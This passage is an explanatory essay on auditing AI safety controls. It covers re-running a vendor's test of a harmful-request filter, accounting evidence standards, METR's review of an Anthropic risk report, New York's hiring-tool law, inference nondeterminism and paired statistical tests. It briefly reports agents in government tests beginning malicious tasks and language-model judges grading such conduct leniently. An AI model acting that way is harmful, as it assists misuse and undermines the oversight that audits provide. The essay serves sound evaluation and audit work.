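# Independent auditing of AI safety controls: why auditors re-run tests, and what a second party's verification can and cannot establish

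## What an audit of an AI safety control consists of

In an audit of an AI safety control, the auditor checks another party's safety claim about the control against evidence and reports the result. A control is a measure meant to prevent or detect harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, a filter on inputs or outputs, a monitor for misuse, a limit on who may use the system, or an isolated environment for risky tests. Developers and vendors build these controls, test them and cite the results. Customers, insurers and regulators have to rely on those results, mostly without seeing how they were obtained.

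*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies with the most capable models. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. According to the paper, both jobs need deep access to information that the company does not publish. The most direct way to verify a claim is to re-run the company's test, which auditors call reperformance, though how much a re-run can establish depends on the claim.

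### One claim, taken apart

In an invented example, a vendor sells a filter that reads each request to a chatbot and stops harmful ones before they reach the model. The vendor says the filter blocks 98% of harmful requests, based on a single test in which the vendor's staff sent 1,000 harmful requests and the filter stopped 980. A company that wants to put the filter in front of its customer-service assistant asks an auditor to check that claim.

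The arithmetic in the vendor's claim is correct, but the auditor can confirm little else from the claim alone. The rest depends on five parts that the claim does not separate: the control, the threat, the criterion, the tested system, and the inference from the test to ordinary use.

The control is the filter, but the model behind it may refuse some harmful requests itself. If the vendor's testers counted every request that produced no harmful answer as a block, they credited the filter with the model's refusals, and a buyer who puts the filter in front of a more compliant model will get a block rate below 98%.

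The threat covers which harms the filter should stop and who is trying to cause them. A curious user's plainly worded requests are easier to catch than those of someone who knows about the filter and is working around it. An average over many kinds of harm can also hide poor performance on one of them. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 requests concerned weapons and that all 20 misses were among them. The filter would then have stopped 98% of all requests but only 60% of those about weapons.

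An audit also needs a criterion, the standard that the evidence has to meet. The vendor's block rate depends on which requests someone classed as harmful and what they counted as a block (a refusal, a warning, half an answer). Someone also has to decide how high a rate is high enough, a decision that can't be made from the vendor's figure alone. Buyers also can't tell from that figure how many harmless requests the filter stops, and a useless filter that rejected everything would score 100% on the vendor's test.

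The tested system is one version of the filter, set to one sensitivity and placed in front of one model. The buyer's assistant may differ from it in ways that matter, for instance by accepting uploaded documents that the filter never reads. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to evaluate a component in isolation and treat the result as if it covered the whole system or organisation.

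The last part of the audit is the inference from test results to future performance. If a filter stopped 980 of 1,000 test requests, the claim that it "blocks 98% of harmful requests" is a prediction about requests that nobody has sent yet. An auditor can fully confirm the test result and still have no grounds for that prediction.

### First, second and third parties

Audit standards classify outside checks by whose interest the auditor serves. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" of obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the criteria. ISO wrote the guidelines for audits of how organisations manage areas such as quality and security, but allows their use for other audits if the auditors have the special competence the subject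 needs.

In a first-party audit, an organisation checks itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a party with an interest in the organisation, or someone acting for that party, checks it. The most common case is a customer auditing a supplier, according to the American National Standards Institute's guide *1st, 2nd & 3rd Party Audits Explained*. In a third-party audit, an independent auditing body (a certifier, government agency or regulator) checks the organisation.

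The filter audit is second-party in the ISO sense because the auditor acts for the buyer, even if it is a separate firm with no shares in either company. By the same rule, if the vendor hires outside consultants to check the filter for its own purposes, their audit is first-party. AI companies use "third party" more loosely, for outside assessors in general, including those the developer hires. A reader who sees the term in a company's safety documents therefore still needs to find out whom the assessor was working for.

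Internal audit is first-party work done with some independence. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a function that reports directly to the board and gives independent assurance about governance, risk management and internal controls. The company may outsource it in part or in full. Internal audit is standard in listed firms, financial services and public bodies, and its advantage over most outside checks is that internal auditors, at least by design, may see everything. For AI developers, the paper distinguishes three levels of audit. Model-level audits test, for example, whether a classifier reliably blocks harmful output under attack. System-level audits cover what surrounds the model, such as access controls, logging and incident response. Governance-level audits examine who can approve or halt a release.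 The filter's block rate belongs to the model level, where Gomez and colleagues expect assurance to become outdated fastest because attack techniques and models keep changing.

An internal auditor at the vendor would be independent of the team that ran the 1,000 requests, but not of the vendor itself, which hopes to sell the filter. ISO asks only that internal auditors be independent of the function under audit where practicable.

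"Second party" can also mean anyone other than the original tester, including the vendor's internal auditor, the buyer's auditor or a government laboratory. The term has this meaning below unless it is marked "in the ISO sense".

### Asking, watching, inspecting, re-running

Financial auditors have standard terms for the ways they gather evidence, and most of these terms also apply to audits of AI safety controls. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, defines audit procedures in its evidence standard, *AS 1105*. The four that matter most for testing a control are inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance.

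For the filter, inquiry means asking the vendor's engineers how they chose the requests and who scored the outcomes. Observation means watching them run the test. Inspection means reading the list of requests, the logs and the scoring sheets. Reperformance means that the auditor sends the 1,000 requests through the filter and counts the blocks. The PCAOB describes it as the "independent execution of procedures or controls" that company staff originally performed. Recalculation, a separate and much smaller procedure in the same standard, means checking the mathematics, which here is dividing 980 by 1,000.

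In *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing a company's internal control over financial reporting, the PCAOB ranks these four procedures by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance. It adds that inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Observation covers only the moment when the auditor is watching, and people may work differently when watched. Inspection is only as reliable as the records, so the PCAOB prefers originals to copies and wants auditors to test the information a company produces, or the controls over it, before relying on it. The same precautions should apply to a log file that the vendor exported for the auditor's visit.

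The ranking concerns only the strength of the evidence about a control. The PCAOB treats relevance as a separate requirement, so the procedure also has to bear on the claim in question. It also holds that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. If the vendor's 1,000 requests have little in common with what the buyer's users will send, a flawless re-run is strong evidence of how the control handles the vendor's requests, but weak evidence of how it will handle the users' requests.

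### Design and operation

Auditors also distinguish a control's design effectiveness from its operating effectiveness. Design effectiveness is whether the control would meet its objective if people operated it as prescribed. Operating effectiveness is whether the control is operating as designed and whether the people who perform it have the necessary authority and competence.

The PCAOB's *AS 2201* lets auditors judge a control's design mainly by inquiry, observation and inspection, and adds reperformance when they test its operation. This suits accounting controls, because an auditor can tell from the written procedure whether a rule requiring two signatures would stop a clerk from paying himself. But nobody can work out from the documentation of a filter built on a trained model what share of harmful requests it will catch, so judging even its design requires running it. The vendor's test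 is best understood as evidence about design, because it shows what the filter can do when it is switched on and set up properly.

Operation concerns how the control runs in live use. An engineer might turn the filter off during an outage and forget to turn it back on, one route into the assistant might bypass it, or it might raise alerts that no employee has the authority to act on. These failures would not lower the score in the vendor's test, so the auditor would not find them by repeating it. To find them, the auditor needs records from live use, or tests on the live system at several points in time. Under the PCAOB's guidance, testing over a longer period provides more evidence than testing over a shorter one, and a re-run that takes one afternoon provides good evidence only about that afternoon.

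Two further rules in *AS 2201* apply well to the filter. First, an auditor can consider a control effective even if it sometimes fails, so whether 20 misses in 1,000 make the filter ineffective depends on the criterion. Second, it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not operating effectively than to conclude that it is. An open route around the filter is enough to conclude that it is ineffective. If the auditor finds no such route, how strongly that supports the filter's effectiveness depends on how thorough the search was.

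### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The accounting standards classify procedures. For AI, the most developed classification by purpose is in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The Forum presents the scheme as a description of what its member firms do or are considering, and does not claim that it is a standard.

The Forum names three functions of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, assessors examine how the developer carried out its own evaluation and whether the conclusions follow. An auditor who re-sends the vendor's 1,000 requests to the filter is doing this. In robustness work, assessors examine the same safety claim with methods they choose themselves, including deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. For the filter, an auditor might hire skilled attackers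 to write new requests. In supplementation, assessors contribute expertise or staff to the developer's internal testing, as when a chemist helps the vendor write better questions about nerve agents. Supplementation may improve the filter more than either of the other two, but it is not an audit, because the chemist has helped to produce the claim.

The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from dangerous levels of capability, while models near or past those levels might also benefit from robustness work. It divides confirmation into replication testing, methodology review and holistic review.

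In replication testing, which is the same as reperformance, assessors run key evaluations again. Sometimes they repeat a whole suite with identical prompts and scoring, but more often they repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. They need a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure. The Forum concedes that meeting these requirements is often difficult.

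In a methodology review, reviewers check whether a test measures what its designers say it measures, without re-running it. For example, they might ask whether a quiz on pathogens captures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of general microbiology. For the filter, they would ask how the vendor's staff picked the 1,000 requests and why they thought them typical. Such a review can expose a badly designed test even when its numbers look fine, but it cannot catch errors that arise only when someone runs the test, such as a scoring script that counts a crashed request as a block.

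In a holistic review, reviewers check each step of the argument from evidence to decision. They look for gaps, circular reasoning, selective use of results, and absence of evidence treated as evidence of absence, as in "We found no way around the filter, so there is none." This form of review is limited because reviewers work from documents, which show how a system is supposed to operate and may not show how it actually does.

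When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it chose to have outsiders review its safety testing rather than repeat it. Its staff had tried to retrain the model to a dangerous level in biology or hacking, to find out whether a malicious actor could. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), repeating that work would have taken infrastructure and skills that are uncommon outside the major laboratories, so the company asked outside assessors to review the methods and results instead. Over several weeks it shared test outputs and details of the retraining with them. The assessors' recommendations led to changes in the final procedure, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had declined the rest. The review improved the test, by OpenAI's own account, but OpenAI still produced the measurements itself.

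OpenAI's general description of its outside assessments supports the same conclusion. It lists three forms: independent evaluations by outside teams using their own methods, methodology reviews, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on tasks from their field. None of the three is intended to repeat OpenAI's own tests, so the list omits reperformance, which is at the top of the accountants' ranking.

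### The questions an audit has to answer

For the filter, and for any control like it, the auditor and the buyer have to work through the following questions.

1. What can the auditor learn by running the vendor's test again that reading the vendor's report would not show?
2. If the filter stops 965 requests in the second run instead of 980, do the two results agree?
3. Does the result hold for the buyer's own set-up, and for the version that the vendor ships next month?
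4. Which flaws in the test will a faithful re-run repeat?
5. What does the auditor get to see, what may it publish, and what does it have to take on the vendor's word?
6. Who chose the auditor, and who pays?
7. What conclusion may the auditor's report state, and with what level of assurance?
8. Once a second party has verified the claim, what does the buyer know that it did not know before?

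## Why auditors re-run a test instead of reading its report

In the filter example, the vendor's staff wrote 1,000 requests, software sent them to the filter and stored the outcomes, a script marked each outcome as a block or a miss, and someone added up the marks and typed 98% into the test report. A reader of the report couldn't tell if there was an error or fabrication at any of these steps. An auditor who sends the requests and marks the outcomes no longer relies on the vendor's account of those two steps, though the vendor still chose the requests.

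As a general rule under the PCAOB's evidence standard, evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else, and evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Reperformance gives the auditor direct evidence because the auditor runs the test instead of watching the vendor's staff run it or reading their account of it.

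Auditors still need to re-run the test when the vendor's testers are skilled. The PCAOB lets auditors of financial controls rely partly on work by others, including company staff, if those people are competent and objective. But it tells auditors not to use the work of anyone with low objectivity, however competent, and to do more of the work themselves as the risk attached to a control rises. The filter's testers may know it better than any outsider, but they work for the company that sells it. The vendor's internal auditors are a better source, because the PCAOB normally expects people whose core job is testing or compliance to be more objective. An outside auditor might rely on their work for a spam filter, but would have less justification for doing so with a filter meant to stop requests about weapons.

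These rules are presumptions, and a sloppy re-run can be worse evidence than a careful report. The auditor still has to read the report to find out what to repeat and whether the test was worth running.

### Four degrees of repetition

"Re-running a test" can mean scoring the stored outputs again, sending the same items through the same system again, writing new items that fit the same description, or testing the claim with a new method. The table shows what each would involve for the filter.

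| Degree of repetition | What the auditor of the filter does | Errors it can catch | Errors it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring stored outputs | Marks and counts the outcomes in the vendor's logs again | Arithmetic slips, faulty marking, requests missing from the count | Invented or altered logs, undocumented settings, badly chosen requests |
| Re-executing the same items on the same system | Sends the vendor's 1,000 requests through the same version of the filter | Invented results, undocumented settings, a lucky run | Requests unlike real ones, a filter tuned to these requests |
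| Fresh items, same description | Writes 1,000 new requests to the vendor's specification | A filter tuned to the old requests, a lucky choice of requests | Threats that the specification leaves out |
| New method | Hires skilled attackers to get harmful requests through | Threats and routes that the vendor never considered | Mistakes in the vendor's records, weaknesses that the attackers also miss |

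Re-scoring goes slightly further than the accountants' recalculation, because the auditor marks each outcome again as well as checking the arithmetic. Re-execution is what accountants call reperformance, and testing by a new method corresponds to the Frontier Model Forum's robustness work.

Fresh test items matter more for a trained filter than for most accounting controls. Suppose the vendor's engineers looked at every miss in an early run and retrained the filter until it caught them. The filter would then do better on those 1,000 requests than on others of the same kind, and re-executing the test would return the same inflated score. New requests written to the same specification would reveal the filter's lower performance. The PCAOB has a milder form of this precaution for financial controls, which is that auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict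 them.

The further the auditor moves from the original test, the harder a disagreement is to interpret. If the same requests give a different result on the same filter, the difference must come from the settings, the marking, the software or chance, and the auditor can look for the cause. If fresh requests give a lower score, the auditor may have written harder ones. If hired attackers get through, the vendor's 98% may still be correct for the original test. Agreement, however, is stronger evidence the further the auditor moves from that test. The Frontier Model Forum says that similar conclusions from independent parties using different methods strengthen confidence in a safety claim, but it also warns that outside assessors' methods vary in quality. An auditor with time for more than one kind of repetition does well to start with the stored outputs and then move further from the original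 test, so that a marking error isn't later mistaken for a weakness in the filter.

### A re-execution, step by step

Suppose the buyer's auditor decides to re-execute the vendor's test. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Before sending any requests, the auditor and the buyer write down the claim they are checking, which is that the current version of the filter, at the settings the vendor ships, blocks at least 97% of these 1,000 requests. They also agree on how to count ambiguous outcomes, such as a warning followed by a full answer or a request that times out. If they wait until the results are in, anyone who wants the filter to pass can choose the rules that help it. They also decide in advance how large a gap to accept between the reported result and the re-run, which takes some statistics.

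The auditor needs the requests, the code that sent and scored them, the settings, and the raw outputs of every run, including abandoned ones. If a vendor runs the test five times and reports only the best result, the buyer can't tell what to expect from a single run.

The auditor then follows one request from the vendor's list to its mark on the scoring sheet. Accountants call this a walkthrough, which the PCAOB describes as following a single transaction from its origin into the financial records, using the same documents and technology as the company's staff. If the auditor cannot trace one request, nobody will be able to explain the results of sending a thousand.

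An auditor who re-runs a test has to decide how much of it to repeat. The PCAOB gives auditors three options: test every item, pick specific items for a reason, or draw a sample. It mentions automation as one circumstance in which testing every item may make sense, and sending 1,000 requests to a filter is easy to automate. If a specialist needed a day to mark each item, the auditor would have to test only some of them. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor who picks specific items cannot project the results to the rest. For example, testing twenty requests chosen because they looked suspicious can reveal a problem with the filter, but the auditor can't use the results to estimate its overall block rate.

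The auditor re-scores the stored outputs and finds that the vendor's script counted five timed-out requests as blocks, because it treated any unanswered request as blocked. The vendor's own rules exclude time-outs. The corrected result is 975 blocks in 995 requests, which is still 98.0%. The auditor reports the mistake anyway, because the same script would give a badly overloaded filter a nearly perfect score.

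The auditor re-runs the test by sending all 1,000 requests from a separate machine and account, using the vendor's sending code and documented settings. Keeping that code leaves fewer possible explanations for any difference in the results. The auditor marks the outcomes with a separate script to avoid repeating any error in the vendor's marking. This time no requests time out, and the filter stops 972 and misses 28.

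Auditors should compare the two runs item by item, because runs can have identical totals even when different requests got through. Of the 995 requests with usable results from both runs, 963 were blocked both times and 15 were missed both times. Another 12 went from block to miss, and five went from miss to block. Seventeen requests therefore changed outcome, although the totals of 980 and 972 differ by only eight.

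When evidence from two sources conflicts, the PCAOB requires auditors to do whatever further work resolves the conflict and to consider what else in the audit it affects. In this example, the auditor sends each of the 17 requests twenty more times. Ten get through only some of the time, so they are borderline cases decided by chance. The other seven get through every time. When the auditor shows these seven to the vendor's engineers, the engineers discover that their testers had raised the filter's sensitivity by one step without recording it. At the higher setting, the filter stops all seven.

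The filter passes the 97% mark at the setting the vendor ships by default, but the vendor's 98% came from a stricter setting. The vendor's documents all gave the default setting, so the auditor could not have found this by reading them.

### What replication finds in practice, and what it costs

The Frontier Model Forum lists similar problems in its account of real replications. Outside assessors who follow the documented procedure may find mistakes in the developer's original implementation of the test. They may also find that the model reacts strongly to small changes in prompt wording that the first team never tried, or that the scoring method has a bias nobody had noticed. Settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, can shift the results in ways that show up only when someone runs the test again.

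The Forum writes that replication "often" reveals such problems, but it gives no counts or named cases. Its members are the developers whose tests would contain the mistakes, so they have little reason to exaggerate. Still, a reader can't tell whether one in three re-runs finds something important or one in thirty.

An assessor who re-runs a test with exactly the same prompts will not discover that its results are sensitive to wording. That sensitivity appears when the assessor changes the wording on purpose, or has to reconstruct a prompt that the developer's documents describe only loosely. Some replication findings therefore depend on the replication being inexact. An auditor who wants to know about wording should re-run the test exactly first and then vary the prompts, to separate the effect of re-running the test from the effect of changing its wording.

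The Forum says that re-running a test takes substantial time and computing resources. Assessors also need both technical skill and knowledge of the relevant danger, such as cybersecurity or biology, and must be able to handle the statistics. Some tests cannot be repeated exactly because the technique would reveal sensitive information, or because it depends on proprietary methods or on infrastructure that the developer cannot share securely. Even when assessors have everything they need, frontier models do not behave identically from one run to the next.

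Because of these costs, assessors tend to repeat only selected evaluations. The Forum gives the example of a developer that reports its model as falling just short of a dangerous threshold for autonomous AI research. Repeating that evaluation is a good use of limited time, since a small error could reverse the conclusion. But the assessor chose it deliberately, which accountants call specific selection, so a matching result is little evidence about the evaluations that nobody repeated.

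### A survey with one answer missing

Checking the underlying records can uncover errors even when nobody repeats the test. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in its February 2026 *Risk Report* that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do autonomously, examined that argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

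Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were no longer informative because its models scored too near the top, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR thought the most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

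Eleven of the 16 gave that answer at first. Anthropic went back to the other five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. While corresponding with METR, however, it disclosed that one participant had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR concluded that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that, after follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

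This was a limited form of re-scoring. METR had the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and it did not survey the staff again. Sending the same form to the same 16 people might have produced the same answers, and it would not have resolved METR's larger objections, which concerned the survey's design. Someone who put the chance at 40% and someone who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box. The survey's opening lines described it as a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could have pushed answers in one direction, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure. METR's earlier experiments on developers' productivity had also made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects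 their own work.

METR also questioned Anthropic's reasoning that a model posed little risk of this kind if it could not fully automate AI research. No survey could settle this point. METR pointed out that a model could speed up AI progress dramatically without full automation, for instance by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans chose the direction. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work, but was uncertain whether that was enough to call the risk low.

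Even so, METR accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any field of research that mattered to the risk. Neither came from Anthropic's report. METR found the company's published evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. METR's evaluations amount to a test of the claim by a new method, although it had not run them for this review. The lack of public reports is weaker support, because a company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it.

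METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April 2026. The updated version leaves out the miscount, because METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

### Thirty-two companies, reviewed twice

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, repeated another body's review. New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates or assess staff for promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the Comptroller published an audit that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

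The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper for its clients. Timko and Schmidt, writing for the consultancy DCI in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, reported that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. The 17 are potential problems, not companies, so the figure does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies had broken the law.

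The control under audit here was the department's review, which the Comptroller's staff repeated on the same items. This makes the case the closest to re-execution, though it was not an exact repetition. The department had a formal enforcement workbook for such reviews, but DLA Piper reports that it neither used the workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. Without a set procedure, two reviewers can reach different totals because one was careless or because the other was stricter. The unused workbook suggests carelessness, but it doesn't prove that all 17 findings are right.

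Nobody has settled the matter since. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and pointed to its limited resources. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all of the potential violations. The audit therefore gives much better reason to doubt the department's single finding than to accept 17 as the true number.

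The 32 companies weren't a random sample either. Timko and Schmidt note that the names came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified companies with published bias audits. Employers that had ignored the law and published nothing could not appear on such a list, so the count can't be used to estimate the city's violation rate. The comparison also covered documents, not the hiring tools, so it provides no evidence about whether any of the tools discriminates.

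The Comptroller's staff also tested the department's complaints system by calling 311, the city's public information line, with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, and that most of the calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools. The calls showed that the department's records were missing complaints people had tried to make. An auditor who had read only those records would have seen very few complaints and might have concluded that there was little to complain about.

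### Why a matching result is still evidence

Both cases drew attention because the second check produced a different result from the first. But a matching result is also informative, because when an auditor re-runs the filter test and gets roughly the vendor's figure, several explanations for that figure become much less likely.

When an auditor re-runs a test and gets the block rate the vendor reported, the match can make three explanations for a misleading figure less likely. The first is that the vendor made it up. A vendor that never ran the test would have to guess the block rate and, if the auditor compares the runs item by item, which requests the filter missed. The second is a mistake, such as a mistyped total or a faulty script. A match makes mistakes unlikely only if the auditor did the work separately, because an auditor who uses the vendor's scoring script will reproduce its bugs.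 The third is that the figure depended on something peculiar to the vendor's team, such as an unrecorded setting or a machine that nobody else has. The more of the set-up the auditor rebuilds from the written instructions, the more a match counts against this explanation.

A re-run that matches the reported result can lower the chance that a vendor's claim rests on a mistake or fabrication. In a rough, hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 claims have one of these faults, and a re-run exposes four in five of them while passing every sound claim. Forty of the faulty claims fail, and ten pass along with the 950 sound ones. The chance that a claim is faulty in this way is therefore 5% before the re-run and about 1% (10 in 960) once it has passed.

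Now suppose that in 300 of the 1,000 cases, spread evenly among sound and unsound claims, the vendor's requests look nothing like what real users send. Unrealistic requests give the same result twice as reliably as realistic ones do, so 30% of the claims that pass still have this flaw.

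## Deciding whether the second result agrees with the first

To pass or fail a claim based on a re-run, an auditor needs a rule for how close the two results must be. Two runs of the same test on the same system usually differ a little, even when both are done honestly, so requiring identical results would fail nearly every claim. But accepting every small difference would miss real changes, such as the unrecorded sensitivity setting in the earlier re-run, where the totals differed by only eight requests.

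In another invented example, the filter missed 20 of 1,000 harmful requests in the vendor's run and 34 of the same 1,000 in the auditor's re-run, and no requests timed out. The auditor has to work out whether chance could plausibly account for the 14 extra misses.

### Why two honest runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. At any temperature above zero the choice is random, so the same request may be refused in one run and answered in another. If a filter is a language model that writes out its verdict, that verdict can vary between runs for the same reason.

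The variation is larger when a model works through a long task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which government AI institutes had two models attempt each of 79 hacking puzzles ten times. One model solved 49% of the puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others, and the other model did so on 57%. On those puzzles, a second attempt could easily have reversed the result of the first.

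A model often gives different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the main cause to how servers group requests. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The number of other people using the service can therefore change the last digits of the model's probabilities, which can change the token the software picks when two are nearly tied.

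The company, an AI developer, measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

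That was one prompt and one model, and the wording of a short biography can change without affecting how a grader would judge it. If a filter scores each request and blocks those above a threshold, rounding can change the decision only for requests that score almost exactly at the threshold. Rounding can affect an agent more, because one different token early in a task can lead it to take a different series of actions.

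An auditor who controls the server, or has the vendor's help, can remove this source of variation, but the model then runs more slowly. In Thinking Machines Lab's own speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later version in SGLang, a program for running models. That version also lets the user fix the random seed of each request, so that outputs repeat even above temperature zero. Different hardware or software versions can still give different results. A repeatable run may also be atypical. With a fixed seed, a request that gets past the filter one time in five might be blocked on every repeat.

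Grading can also cause differences, particularly now that a second language model often does the scoring, as the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* notes. Seah and colleagues compared two language-model judges with human annotators on whether an agent had behaved safely. Depending on the language of the task, one judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. When an agent began a malicious task and paused to ask a question, the humans failed it for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. One judge recorded that an agent had started the harmful task but still classed the outcome as an outright refusal.

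Marking a filter's outcomes is easier than judging an agent's conduct, but even a good grader's errors can substantially inflate a low miss rate. Suppose the filter really misses 20 requests and the grader wrongly marks 1% of the 980 blocks as misses. The auditor will count about 30. A vendor and an auditor whose graders have different error rates can get different results even if the filter behaved identically in both runs. Using the same grader can lead them to agree on the wrong number. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) credits Feng and colleagues with one method for calibrating an imperfect judge before certifying that a failure rate is below some limit.

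Tests that reach outside the laboratory also depend on services the tester doesn't control. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists flaky services and missing files among the faults that make a model look weaker than it is. In the hacking puzzles, both models failed one task on all ten attempts. In the case the institutes examined, the agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a browser. A permanent fault like that makes runs agree for a bad reason, while an intermittent fault makes them disagree. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, although a fault in the log may not have caused the failure. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that each step from testing a model to testing a system to testing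 several agents together adds sources of variance.

### How much 1,000 requests can tell

The vendor's miss rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance introduces, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.44 percentage points,

where p is the miss rate and n the number of requests. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which gives 1.1% to 2.9%. That simple formula is inaccurate for rates near zero. Wilson's interval, a standard correction, gives 1.3% to 3.1%. The 95% describes the method: if many testers each drew 1,000 requests in the same way and computed an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true miss rate.

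The Wilson interval for the auditor's 34 misses runs from 2.4% to 4.7%. The two intervals overlap, but this doesn't show that the results agree, though readers often assume it does. Intervals can overlap even when chance is a poor explanation for the difference, so the auditor has to test the difference itself.

These intervals also treat the 1,000 requests as a random sample from a larger supply. That is appropriate if the claim is about harmful requests in general. If the claim is only that the filter blocks at least 97% of *these* 1,000, the choice of requests adds no uncertainty, and only the filter's responses to them can vary from day to day. By that standard, the vendor's run passes with 98.0% and the re-run fails with 96.6%.

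Reported standard errors may themselves be too small. *Best Practices for Evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats a standard error beside the score as the minimum to report. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises work by Messing that found typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the vendor's standard error of 0.44 points were too small by that much, the true standard error would be between 0.7 and 1.1 points.

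### Separate samples or matched pairs

If the auditor has only the two totals, the available test treats the runs as separate samples. It starts by assuming that nothing has changed, so that both runs share one miss rate, and the best estimate of that rate is 54 misses in 2,000, or 2.7%. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.027 × 0.973 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.72 percentage points.

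The observed difference of 1.4 points is 1.93 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of 0.053. If nothing had changed, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about once in 19 such comparisons. The usual convention counts a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference, so the auditor has narrowly failed to find one.

But the runs weren't separate samples, because both used the same 1,000 requests. If the auditor has each run's result for every request, they can pair the results by request.

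| | Blocked in the re-run | Missed in the re-run |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocked in the vendor's run** | 962 | 18 |
| **Missed in the vendor's run** | 4 | 16 |

Only the 22 requests whose outcome flipped give evidence about a change, since the other 978 had the same outcome both times. If the filter and its settings were the same, each of the 22 was as likely to flip one way as the other, so the flips should behave like 22 tosses of a fair coin. They split 18 to 4. Of the 2²² = 4,194,304 possible sequences of 22 tosses, 9,109 have four heads or fewer, and as many have four tails or fewer. The chance of a split at least this lopsided is therefore 18,218 / 4,194,304, or about 0.004. This is the exact McNemar test.

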